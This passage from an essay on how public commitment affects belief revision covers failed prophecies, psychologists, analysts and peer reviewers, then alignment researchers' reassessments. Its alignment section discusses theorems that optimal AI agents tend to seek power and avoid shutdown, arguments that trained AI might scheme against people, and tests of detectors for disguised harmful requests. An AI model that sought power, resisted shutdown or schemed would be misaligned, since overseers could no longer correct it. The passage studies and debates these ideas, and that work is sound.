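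Kelly also cites Riecken's private notes for December 18 against the book, because they mention "a great deal of proselytizing". This is weaker evidence than the letters, since the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, and a defender of the book could say that the proselytizing began with that first disappointment.

Recruiting seems to have stopped soon after the flood failed to arrive. An observer who joined the group on Christmas Day saw no sign of it. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps the group's spirits had risen instead. Within two years, Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Her 1954 group dissolved, but she went on to teach as Sister Thedra, and her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly,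 the volumes contain no defense of the flood prediction or of the message that explained its failure.

The notes also show that the observers took an active part in the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority, and Riecken told a member that he belonged to two mystical brotherhoods. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a prophetic dream about a flood and pretended to write down messages from extraterrestrials. Martin took the arrival of such people as independent confirmation of her beliefs.

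On the night itself, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why no saucer had come, then walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied with the speech that best supports the book's theory. He said he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message that saved the prophecy.

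It is hard to say what the group would have done without him. A man comforting a doubter will naturally sound sure of himself. But the reason Laughead gave, that he had already sacrificed so much, didn't come from Riecken. Laughead also said he wouldn't doubt even if the group had to tell the press it had been wrong. If he meant it, he was more worried about losing the belief than about looking inconsistent, which fits dissonance theory better than impression management.

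### How much Martin and her followers gave up

Kelly writes that Martin recanted, but *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's news article about Kelly's study, describes something short of an admission of error. Martin reinterpreted the rescue as a spiritual one. She gave up the prediction by denying that she had ever quite made it. The forum researcher might similarly reply that her plan had never really depended on the assumption the commenter attacked. Someone who does this has changed her belief but is still trying to look consistent.

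The historian Aaron Gulyas told the outlet that Kelly focused narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their UFO beliefs. All three later studied messages from extraterrestrials while in Latin America. Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but doesn't think they weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. The laboratory experiments on dissonance have to be judged separately in any case.

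Kelly replies to the point about UFO beliefs by comparing Martin's followers to the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844. *When Prophecy Fails* uses the Millerites as another example of failed prophecy, but doesn't hold that they should have given up Christianity, so Kelly argues that Martin's followers could likewise go on believing in flying saucers. This seems a fair reply to the book, but the failed prophecy should still have lowered the followers' confidence in messages from space somewhat, and nothing suggests that it did.

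Kelly also acknowledges that members kept believing for up to several days, and that he found no record of the Laugheads formally recanting. The evidence that the couple stopped believing in the flood is mostly their silence about it. They had other reasons to be silent, including that a court had taken custody of their youngest daughter and that Charles had been accused of being insane. But they kept writing and speaking to UFO enthusiasts, who would have been sympathetic, and apparently never defended the prophecy to them.

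His charge that the authors knowingly misrepresented the case is harder to establish than the interference. The notes show that Festinger and his colleagues left out a great deal, but they may have done so because they were convinced that their theory was right.

Martin and the Laugheads had taken a public position by December, when newspapers were mocking them. The record has no equally convinced people who kept the belief to themselves to compare them with. Some less committed members drifted away before the final deadline, but they probably believed less from the start. Observers also encouraged belief while the authorities discouraged it, so the case can't show how strongly commitment affected anyone.

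Later studies of failed prophecies, which Kelly reviews, give little support to the idea that failure makes people recruit harder. Hardyck and Braden looked for the effect in a Pentecostal group in 1962 and didn't find it, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. Some scholars of religion argue that groups usually survive such failures. Kelly objects that scholars are unlikely to study a group that collapses in a week, so the known cases overstate how often groups survive.

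### Psychologists and replication results

Researchers who study scientists can at least record what people believed beforehand. McDiarmid (2021), in the doctoral dissertation *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, analyzed responses from 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upward. (A version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021).) Participants read summaries of up to three published experiments that large teams were about to repeat. For each, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was non-trivial (larger than 0.1 standard deviations). A year to 18 months later, they read the replication results and answered again.

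McDiarmid used the first answers to calculate how far each person should move. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is 0.25 standard deviations and she is 85% sure that the effect is more than trivial. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be about 0.145. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

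(0.25 / 0.145² + 0.05 / 0.05²) / (1 / 0.145² + 1 / 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

The replication gets more than eight times the weight of her guess. Her new uncertainty is about 0.047, and her probability that the effect is above 0.1 should drop from 85% to 27%.

The table gives the average probabilities that psychologists reported, depending on which way the replication should have moved them.

| Replication called for | Before | After | Benchmark | Share of the distance covered |
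|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% | about 60% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% | about 40% |

These changes are large and in the right direction, but smaller than the benchmark requires. The benchmark may be too strict, because it treats the replication as a perfect test of the original effect, apart from sampling error. A psychologist might reasonably think that the new team changed something important. If she gave that a 40% chance, and in that case kept her old view, she should end up at about 28% after a failed replication (0.4 × 63 + 0.6 × 5), which matches the participants' average. When the replication succeeded, the same doubt would justify about 85%, but the average was 80%, so this doubt doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

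McDiarmid tested this objection by looking only at cases where participants gave the replication the highest quality rating and reported only minor differences from the original. These participants came closer to the benchmark. Their figure was 17% against the benchmark's 4% for disappointing results, and 83% against 98% for encouraging ones. The difficulty is worse when people have to apply a result somewhere new. *Understanding education policy preferences*, a survey experiment with officials in 35 developing countries, compared officials' estimates of a study's effect before they saw the result with their later estimates of the same project's effect in their own country. An official who expects schools at home to be different has a good reason not to revise their estimate all the way to the study's result.

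The psychologists showed little sign of protecting their favorite findings. When a finding failed to replicate, people who were more personally invested in it lowered their confidence more than others did, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people who started out equally confident, each extra point of personal investment on a five-point scale went with a final estimate only about two percentage points higher. Some participants had predicted how they would respond to various results, and they changed their minds more than they had predicted. When confidence should have fallen, their forecasts implied an average of 31%, but the actual average was 28%. When it should have risen, they forecast 70% and reached 80%.

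None of this tests public commitment, because participants gave their estimates to the researchers rather than to colleagues, and nobody reminded them of their first answers a year later. Everyone gave a first estimate, so there was no uncommitted group for comparison. Of the 1,820 people who completed the first part, many didn't return or didn't qualify for the analysis, and those who came back may have been more interested in replication evidence than most. Participants could also have overstated how much they had changed their minds, since psychologists know that good scientists are supposed to respond to data.

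These psychologists revised their beliefs too little even with no audience and only a weak commitment, perhaps because people tend to give too much weight to what they learned first. So when someone in a public dispute revises too little, the public commitment may not be the cause. If the forum researcher moves from 70% to 55% when she should have moved to 44%, she may have done no worse than someone who never posted.

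Other surveys also find that researchers' beliefs move in the right direction. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which psychologists read about four experiments testing the predictions of an invented or unfamiliar theory. They believed the theory more when more of the results were significant.

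An exact repetition moved them more than a looser test of the same idea. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports on teams who analyzed the same data to test whether religious people report greater well-being. Afterward, 45% of the teams considered the hypothesis more likely, 10% considered it less likely and 45% hadn't changed their view. Most teams had expected the result, and a four-point scale can't register a small change, so those who reported no change weren't necessarily stubborn.

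### Stock analysts with unusual forecasts

Sell-side analysts work for brokerages and publish forecasts of companies' earnings for investors. Their mistakes are hard to hide. In an interview study of failing stock recommendations, Lee, Aleksanyan et al. observe that clients, colleagues and the media are all watching the analysts.

*Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* (Beshears and Milkman, 2011) uses 130,499 pairs of forecasts that 6,202 analysts made between 1990 and 2008. Each pair consists of an analyst's forecasts of a company's annual earnings, one made before the company announced quarterly results and one made after.

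Suppose the consensus, or middle forecast, for first-quarter earnings is $1.00 per share, and one analyst forecasts $1.10. The company then reports $0.90, so she departed from the consensus in the wrong direction. Beshears and Milkman asked whether analysts in her position respond less to the news than those who had agreed with the consensus, after allowing for the size of each analyst's error. They also compared each analyst's forecasts for a company with her other forecasts for the same company, so general stubbornness can't explain the result.

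For every extra 10 cents of surprise, analysts at the consensus moved their forecast for the year by 5.7 cents in the direction of the news. Analysts whose quarterly forecast had been one standard deviation from the consensus, on the wrong side, moved theirs by only 3.8 cents, about a third less. The pattern held for both good and bad news, and more experienced analysts were no less prone to it.

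Beshears and Milkman used the actual full-year earnings to check whether these analysts were right to hold firm, since they may have known something that others didn't. When they recalculated the forecasts without the extra stubbornness, the forecasts were more accurate on average. The analysts would have done best by responding slightly more to the surprise than colleagues with consensus forecasts did.

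This is a rare case in which people had taken a truly public position and a later outcome showed that they had revised it too little. But it doesn't isolate the effect of publicity, because the analysts at the consensus had published their forecasts too. The study compares unusual public positions with ordinary ones. An analyst with an unusual view has probably spent more time defending it and may trust her own research too much. She might have been just as stubborn about a private forecast. The study also left out analysts who issued no new forecast in the following quarter, who may have been the most stubborn.

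Analysts could also have stuck to their forecasts to please clients. In Falk and Zimmermann's letter-counting experiment, principals preferred agents who gave consistent estimates. Beshears and Milkman tested for a similar reward using *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list of top analysts, which is based on a survey of clients. Analysts on the list tend to be paid more. Those who more often stuck to wrong, unusual forecasts were slightly less likely to make the list. For a typical analyst who hadn't been on it before, a one-standard-deviation increase in this stubbornness lowered the chance from 4.0% to about 3.7%.

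The difference is small, and clients may have been reacting to something else about these analysts. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the analysts were sensibly protecting their reputations, though they may have tried to and misjudged what clients wanted. Clients had more information than the principals in the experiment, who saw only how far apart two estimates were. Investors soon learn what a company earned, so they can tell a consistent analyst from an accurate one.

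### People who inherit a decision

A change of leadership in an organization sometimes provides a better comparison. Beshears and Milkman describe a study by Staw, Barsade and Koput of 132 California banks over nine years in the 1980s. After a change of executives, banks were more likely to set money aside for bad loans and write them off, but recognizing bad loans didn't predict that executives would leave. This is what one would expect from Staw's experiment with business students, because the new executives hadn't approved the loans.

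A new executive also has a selfish reason to report every bad loan in the first year, while the previous management can still take the blame. So the old executives may have recognized too few losses, or the new ones too many, and the pattern alone doesn't show which.

In another of the field studies that Beshears and Milkman review, Schoorman studied supervisors in a large public organization. Supervisors who had supported hiring or promoting someone later rated that person's work more favorably than other supervisors did. Those who had taken part in the decision and opposed it gave lower ratings than others. Commitment could explain both results, but so could a lasting difference of opinion, since supervisors who disagree about which qualities matter in a candidate will probably also disagree about which matter in the job. Colleagues involved in the decision presumably knew who had supported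 whom, but Schoorman did not compare these supervisors with any who had formed an opinion and kept quiet.

### Peer reviewers and a broken graph

Researchers often complain that peer reviewers ignore their replies. At NeurIPS 2016, a large AI conference, reviewers changed their scores in only about 10% of reviews after the authors responded. The reviewers may have been sticking to their first scores, or the replies may have been weak.

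Liu, Jecmen and colleagues separated these explanations with a randomized trial in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023). They recruited 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, to review a fake paper. Half saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved results substantially. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise.

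| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If reviewers were holding on to their first scores, the revised scores should have stayed below those in the last column, but Liu and colleagues found no significant difference on either measure. Still, only 15 of the 54 reviewers with the frozen graph changed their overall score, and 22 changed their score for the evidence. A low rate of change is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness. Many reviewers who kept their score apparently had no reason to change it, because the better graph didn't matter much to their overall opinion.

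The result for the overall score is less reassuring than the averages suggest, because its confidence interval includes a shortfall as large as the original difference between the groups. The graph had a clearer effect on the score for the evidence, and the reviewers made up the whole gap there, so that result is more informative. The 13 least confident reviewers with the frozen graph ended up half a point below their counterparts on the overall score, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

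Unlike the other records, the trial compares people who had already given a judgment with people who hadn't. But the first judgment was barely public. One experimenter saw it in a video call, and Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the other reviewers and the paper's authors, whose presence at a real conference might make a reviewer defend a score to save face. The broken graph also gave reviewers an excuse to raise their scores without admitting that they had misread anything, whereas a reviewer who gives way to an author's reply often has to admit a misreading.

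Real conferences add social pressure in both directions. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of another conference, ACL 2018, in which a reviewer's final score depended mostly on their first score and on how far that score was from the other reviewers' scores, and only marginally on the authors' replies. The reviewers may have been deferring to each other, like Deutsch and Gerard's students, or they may have treated a colleague's independent opinion as better evidence than an author's defense of her own paper.

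### Slow revision and reversal

The analysts and psychologists gave new evidence too little weight, as we would expect from the laboratory experiments. Like the people who had written down an estimate of the peas in a bowl, the analysts would have been more accurate if they had responded more. The peer reviewers were the exception. They had a technical fault as an excuse, and the correction replaced what they had judged, whereas the people estimating peas had to decide how far to trust strangers over their own eyes.

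The records give much less support to the more dramatic claim that contrary evidence strengthens committed people's beliefs. The women in Kiesler's petition study did become more willing to volunteer after reading an attack on their cause, and *When Prophecy Fails* has long seemed to show the same effect on a larger scale. But Martin's followers apparently stopped defending the flood prophecy within weeks or months. Psychologists personally invested in a finding became much less confident in it when it failed to replicate, and even the analysts with unusual forecasts revised them toward the news, though not far enough.

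Part of the reason may be that these people faced evidence that was hard to reinterpret for long. The flood was predicted for a specific date, the companies published their earnings, and the replication teams had announced their methods in advance. An objection on a forum is rarely as decisive, so an author could resist it for longer and with less embarrassment.

None of the studies compared public positions with private ones, so how much the audience contributed remains unknown. Professional forecasters would be good subjects for such a comparison. Researchers could ask each economist for regular forecasts, publish a random half under the economist's name and keep the rest confidential, telling the economist beforehand which would be published. If the economists revised their named forecasts less after the same news, and those forecasts were less accurate as a result, the audience would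 be the most likely cause.

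## Case records from alignment researchers who argued in public

Nobody has run an experiment like that on alignment researchers, but a few have left dated records in which they argue for an agenda and later reassess it. In the three most detailed records, Alex Turner came to think he had misdirected his work on theorems about power-seeking, a Google DeepMind team moved on from a tool for reading neural networks after testing it, and John Wentworth has largely kept to a plan he has updated every year since 2021.

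### Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems

Alignment researchers had long argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, wanted to express this argument mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of it for simplified environments in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The proof covers optimal policies, which are rules of behavior that collect as much reward as possible.

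In a toy example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a room with three exits, each ending in a different state. If we assign rewards to the four end states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is optimal three times in four. With 99 exits, it would be optimal 99 times in 100. An optimal agent would therefore usually choose the right door because it keeps more options open, even if the agent doesn't want power.

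In September 2021, Turner discussed the work with Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The main dispute was over what the theorems implied about real AI systems. In a forum thread, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so no trained system would come close to it. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases.

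Turner disagreed, replying that idealized cases are a sensible place to start, as a spherical cow is for a physicist. He ended the exchange "highly skeptical" that his theory could make anyone reason worse. He later wrote in the thread that Ngo had been very right and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He called not listening "a serious error" that had made his work much less useful.

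He didn't date the note, so we can't tell from it how long the change took. His papers and essays give a rougher timetable. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which a major conference accepted in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. Their new result requires only that people can redirect the decision-making process toward different outcomes by changing some setting, such as its goal. Suppose the agent at the two doors considers two randomly chosen end states out of the four and heads for the better one. It often misses the best state, but it still goes through the right door three times in four.

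This answered part of Ngo's objection, but Turner's doubts went further. He wrote on his website that he had become much more excited about another agenda, shard theory, and had felt reluctant to post the second paper because it might reinforce a way of thinking about AI that he now considered subtly misguided. In March 2024, two and a half years after the interview, he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving the theorems.

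Turner said the reason was a mistake he traced to some of the field's founding texts. They describe reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by scoring its behavior, as creating a system that tries to get a high score. Turner argues that the score mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that whether the trained network aims for a high score is a separate question. If he is right, we can learn little about a trained system's goals from a theorem about which behavior would score highest.

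Turner has never retracted the mathematics. He says he is still proud of the first paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He has added disclaimers about reward to it, and he has changed his view of what the theorems are evidence for. Someone who checked only whether he had withdrawn the paper would conclude that he hadn't changed his mind.

Turner may have taken two and a half years to agree because of lock-in, or because he needed to work on the problem for longer to see the force of Ngo's argument, which no experiment could settle at the time. He blames himself for not listening, which could reflect consistency pressure or ordinary overconfidence, but he doesn't say that having argued in public made it harder to agree. In the same thread he conceded a smaller point after Ngo sent him a private message, so readers couldn't see all of even this unusually open disagreement.

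Turner also committed himself to a new claim in the 2024 essay. He attacks the argument that, because most possible AI systems are schemers, training will probably produce one that schemes against people. He says this provides roughly no evidence, and jokes that he is an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he wrote two papers on them. He considers "the case closed" until defenders of the argument offer a better one. Having made such a bold claim in public, he now has a reason to stay consistent with it, though he did name something that would make him reconsider.

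### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

Turner's critics had no easy way to test whether his theorems applied to real systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was in a better position. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers that mean little to people. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those lists as a combination of a few active components, called latents, chosen from a large set. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept people could recognize. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed the team's two main goals as making sparse autoencoders work on larger models and studying the basic science behind them.

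Nobody had a list of the "true" concepts inside a model to check the latents against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set a practical test. If sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already let researchers do something useful that they couldn't easily do otherwise. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal numbers.

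The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single latent couldn't learn even the training examples. One using about 20 latents learned them and did well on similar prompts, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

After these disappointing results, the team wondered whether the test had been unfair to the autoencoders, which it had trained on general text and not on conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap. This made the comparison fairer, though a critic could see it as protecting a favorite method, since people tend to look harder for faults in results they dislike. The team did report that the extra training hadn't rescued the method.

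Smith and colleagues then announced that they were giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) dates the announcement to March 2025, 11 months after the first progress update. Smith and colleagues said their own result alone wouldn't have made them change direction. They also relied on three other projects in which similar tools had performed disappointingly on related tasks, and on how few clear successes anyone had reported.

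The number of disappointing results mattered. Suppose someone was 70% confident that sparse autoencoders would transform the field, and that each disappointing result was twice as likely if they wouldn't as if they would. One such result should lower her confidence to about 54%, and four independent ones should lower it to about 13%. The real results weren't fully independent, because a flaw common to current autoencoders could have affected all of them, so the correct figure would be between the two.

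One could also argue that the team changed its mind too much. One commenter pointed out that the test also assumed that a detector using a few understandable concepts should work better on unfamiliar cases. If that is false, even a perfect autoencoder could lose to a linear probe. The team had itself become less sure of this assumption, which makes its result weaker evidence than it first appears but doesn't affect the other projects' results.

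The team still considered sparse autoencoders useful for catching flaws in its data, such as formatting differences that revealed which prompts were harmful, and said it might return to the research if somebody made progress on the main problems. By the end of the year, about 20 months after announcing its original goals, the team had made a larger change. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and toward work that researchers can check on today's models.

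According to AI Frontiers, the month after the announcement about autoencoders, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on this kind of interpretability and predicting something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The two companies may both have read the evidence correctly, because sparse autoencoders are only one interpretability method. Still, their different responses show that the same results left a lot of room for judgment.

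A team may also find it easier to drop a method than a single author does to drop an agenda, because an author whose reputation rests on one idea has more to lose. This team's members could keep their jobs and move to other projects in the same field. They had also presented their earlier work as a progress update that included negative results, so reporting more negative results was consistent with what they had done before.

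### John Wentworth's yearly plan

Wentworth (2021), in *The Plan*, set out a program with two main steps, first clearing up basic confusions about what agents are and then building an AI that learned human values and acted on them. He gave it "better than a 50/50 chance" of working in time, and thought human-level AI was most likely 10 to 15 years away. He expected alignment research to settle on shared questions and tools within about five years.

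Most of Wentworth's work concerns abstraction. In a box of gas, a vast number of molecules collide, and each collision magnifies any error in predicting where they will go. Before long, the only information that still helps predict the gas's behavior is its energy, volume and number of molecules. That would be as true for an alien or an AI as for a person. Wentworth hopes that many everyday concepts are natural in this sense, so that an AI's internal concepts would often match ours and researchers could learn to find them.

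Wentworth changed his mind about parts of his plan quite quickly. By December 2022 he had stopped treating human values as the only target worth considering. He had largely ignored corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because he doubted it was a coherent idea. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and another look at the old research persuaded him that his reasons had been wrong. He now thought researchers should find out which targets an AI could naturally represent before choosing one, and he built this into the plan in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023).

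His forecasts have done less well. In 2021 he hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022, but a year later he reported that this "basically didn't happen". The theory had advanced faster than he expected and the applications more slowly, which he described as a possible warning that the theory was losing touch with reality. At the end of 2024 he wrote that it had been a mistake for him and his colleague David Lorell to spend three or four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. He had also largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a common approach, and he now put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%".

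In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) says that the plan hasn't changed much in recent years and that he and Lorell are now looking for the next breakthrough in the theory, though they don't yet know what it will be. He justifies keeping the plan by calling abstraction a robust bottleneck, a problem that many different plans would have to solve.

A researcher can have good reason to continue a line of work after one plan fails if other plans also need it. Suppose four plans each have a 10% chance of being the one that works, and three of them need a theory of abstraction. If one of those three turns out to be hopeless, the theory still matters to two plans with a combined chance of 20%, so the work loses only a third of its value. Wentworth's change of target in 2022 fits this pattern, since he dropped a goal and kept working on something he expected to need for the alternatives too.

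The argument doesn't answer doubts about the theory itself. One reader of the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humor may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might never form them naturally. The same reader thought progress looked slow, given Wentworth's estimate a year earlier that he and Lorell needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track. Another reader argued that people had already made at least 10,000 contributions to our understanding of concepts as important as this one, with most of the work still to do. These objections are serious because they would apply to every plan that relies on the theory, but neither reader proposed a test that could settle them.

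Wentworth also wrote in 2021 that he wouldn't shift strategy much unless human-level AI was only 18 to 24 months away. Until then, he thought, even partial progress on the theory would be worth more than anything else he could do. In persisting, he was partly following a rule he had already published, so he can't have invented it to excuse later disappointments.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on his own estimate of how much time is left. At the end of 2024 he guessed that the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models was overblown. If so, he expected about ten more years, and probably an "AI winter", a period of falling interest and investment, within the next year or so. If not, he thought AI might be able to improve itself in two or three years. No winter has come. Suppose he was 60% confident in the slower future, and a winter by now had a 70% chance in that future and a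 10% chance in the faster one. The absence of a winter should then cut his confidence in the slower future to about 33%. On these invented figures, he should now think the moment he named for changing strategy is much closer than it seemed in 2024.

Of the three cases, this one seems the most likely to be justified persistence. Wentworth lowered his odds, admitted specific mistakes, changed the plan's target and gave a reason for continuing that doesn't depend on what he had said before. None of that shows he lowered his odds far enough. Readers who think abstraction is a bottleneck will probably find his decision to continue sensible, and others will probably think he should have stopped years ago.

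### Richard Ngo's downvote

Pressures other than consistency can also distort a public argument. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI capabilities while believing that they were making AI safer, and that their community was far too reluctant to criticize AI companies. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, includes himself. While preparing the essay, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi that was relevant to this reluctance and found that he had given it a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. He writes that he was horrified at "how sycophantic my past self was", and thinks he downvoted the post because he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

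Ngo describes a fear of offending allies. He could have felt it without ever having posted about OpenAI, and he might also have felt it if he had criticized the company the week before. LessWrong doesn't show readers who voted which way, so nobody could have accused him of inconsistency if he had voted differently. His fear is closer to the pressure on Deutsch and Gerard's students who were competing as a group, some of whom felt obligated to the others.

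The two pressures call for different remedies. Suppose the researcher with the series hopes to work with a company she has never mentioned. Keeping her drafts private or attaching probabilities to her claims wouldn't make her less afraid of upsetting it. Comments from people with nothing to gain from the company might help more. An author can also be under both pressures at once, for example if she has spent years telling readers that the company can be trusted.

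Ngo is reconstructing his reasons years later, and he says only that he thinks this was why. The explanation also supports his essay's thesis. But it reflects badly on his past conduct, and few people would have known about the downvote if he hadn't mentioned it.

Much of Ngo's essay is about Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. Ngo credits Christiano with correctly predicting that AI would advance more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. But he thinks Christiano's work on human feedback helped make products like ChatGPT possible, and he rejects Christiano's later defense of that work.

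Christiano has written that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations rather than with human feedback. Ngo answers by citing an OpenAI finding that people preferred the output of a small model trained with human feedback to that of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. This is good evidence that feedback made the models more helpful, but weaker evidence about whether the public would have ignored a chatbot trained by imitation, which is what they disagree about.

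Ngo thanks Christiano for recording his thinking in enough detail that someone could look for mistakes in it a decade later. He contrasts this with people whose influence is harder to trace. For instance, he says that Amodei, while at OpenAI around 2018, wrote a long document arguing that AI would improve mainly through greater computing power, and never released it. The person who published the most therefore receives the most detailed criticism, and Ngo warns that readers could easily conclude that this person was also the most responsible.

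### Authors' reviews of old posts

LessWrong's Annual Review is an obvious time for authors to reassess their own work. A self-review is dated and refers to a fixed text, so readers can compare what the author claimed with what she now thinks. She is also answering a general invitation rather than giving in to a particular critic.

Turner made the revisions described above by editing an old comment, writing notes on his website and publishing an essay, while Wentworth made his in yearly updates. A review of somebody else's post can also record a change in the reviewer's own views. In his 2024 essay, Turner quotes his review of a well-known post by Yudkowsky that lists reasons to expect an AI catastrophe. Turner explained that the post had made him more optimistic because reading it made him realize how vague many of the classic arguments were.

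Reader reviews are less useful for this purpose. One reader gave *The Plan* a score of +9 and praised it for laying out the problem so clearly that he felt he could work on it himself, which is a fair reason to value a research plan but doesn't show whether its forecasts came true. Another gave the 2022 update +4 and said that annual reflections from someone working full-time on one approach had been "sorely lacking". If that is right, Wentworth's record is unusual, and he may not be typical of authors who keep to an agenda.

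A self-review has biases too. The author decides whether to write one, and knows that other members are about to vote on the post. She might play down a mistake to protect the post's score, or emphasize it because the forum admires people who admit they were wrong. Falk and Zimmermann assumed in their model that observers would take a change of mind as a sign of weakness. On a forum where observers take it as a sign of honesty, authors could feel pressure to announce a change of mind, and some might announce a bigger one than they had made.

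### Changes of mind that leave no record

We can't use these cases to estimate how often alignment researchers revise their views, because we chose cases where both the earlier and later positions were written down in enough detail to compare. Researchers who leave such a record are probably more willing than most to discuss their mistakes. Others may stop posting about an agenda and move to other work without saying whether they lost confidence in it, ran out of money or lost interest.

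The gaps could make changes of mind look rarer or more common than they are. Imagine that 100 researchers publish agendas and 40 of them later lose confidence. If half of those who keep their confidence write an update, but only a quarter of the others do, readers will find 30 reaffirmations and 10 changes of mind, and will think that 25% changed their minds when the true figure is 40%. But suppose that a change of mind makes a better story, so three-quarters of those who lost confidence write about it and only a quarter of the rest write an update. Readers will then find 30 changes of mind and 15 reaffirmations, and will think that two-thirds changed their minds.

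The dates have a similar problem, because they show when someone announced a change, not when it happened. Turner had doubts about his theorems some time before he published his 2024 essay. The Google DeepMind announcement covers a whole team, and some members may have lost faith in sparse autoencoders months before the others, or never lost it. We therefore can't infer from the intervals of 11 months and two and a half years who was more stubborn, even before accounting for how different the evidence was.

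There is also no comparison group, since nobody knows how quickly Turner or Wentworth would have changed his mind if he had not published his ideas. Publishing could have made each of them slower to accept objections but still led him to change his mind sooner, because it exposed him to those objections.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. Ngo says he can find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years working there. He holds this against Christiano, while accepting that people rarely criticize their employers. But Ngo also understands that Christiano argued inside the company against its strategy of building ever larger language models. Someone who read only the public record would have assumed that Christiano agreed with the strategy.

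## Whether to publish an alignment agenda early or wait

The researcher could have kept her series private until she finished all eight posts. Nobody would then have seen her defend the false assumption, but the commenter couldn't have pointed it out either. People in AI safety have argued for both choices, and several have written out their reasons.

### The case for posting early

Outside readers can find mistakes that an author can't see, because they know things she doesn't and have no attachment to her plan. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Nate Soares (2018) explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* and listed the losses MIRI expected, which he thought would be "substantial". MIRI would get less of this feedback from researchers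 elsewhere, find it harder to recruit people and attract donors, and stop helping other researchers by sharing ideas as they came up.

He also acknowledged that delay leaves other people less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that somebody will waste effort rediscovering it. Publishing early can also save effort when a plan fails. If a commenter shows in March that the researcher's plan can't work, anyone else considering it can drop it then too.

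A public record also lets readers hold an author to account. They can notice that her fifth post contradicts her second, or that she is still working on something her own arguments no longer support. But this works only with readers who understand the plan well enough to see what a criticism implies for the rest of it. An author who mainly wants to avoid blame can satisfy a less careful critic by changing one sentence, without considering how the criticism affects her other beliefs.

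Writing can expose mistakes even before anyone reads it. In *Learning By Writing*, Holden Karnofsky describes reading a few prominent pieces on each side of a question, then writing down a bold answer long before he feels qualified to have one. He defends it as aggressively as he can, but this "generally fails almost immediately". He then lists the weaknesses, reads whatever seems most likely to change his mind, and revises his answer or tries arguing for the opposite one.

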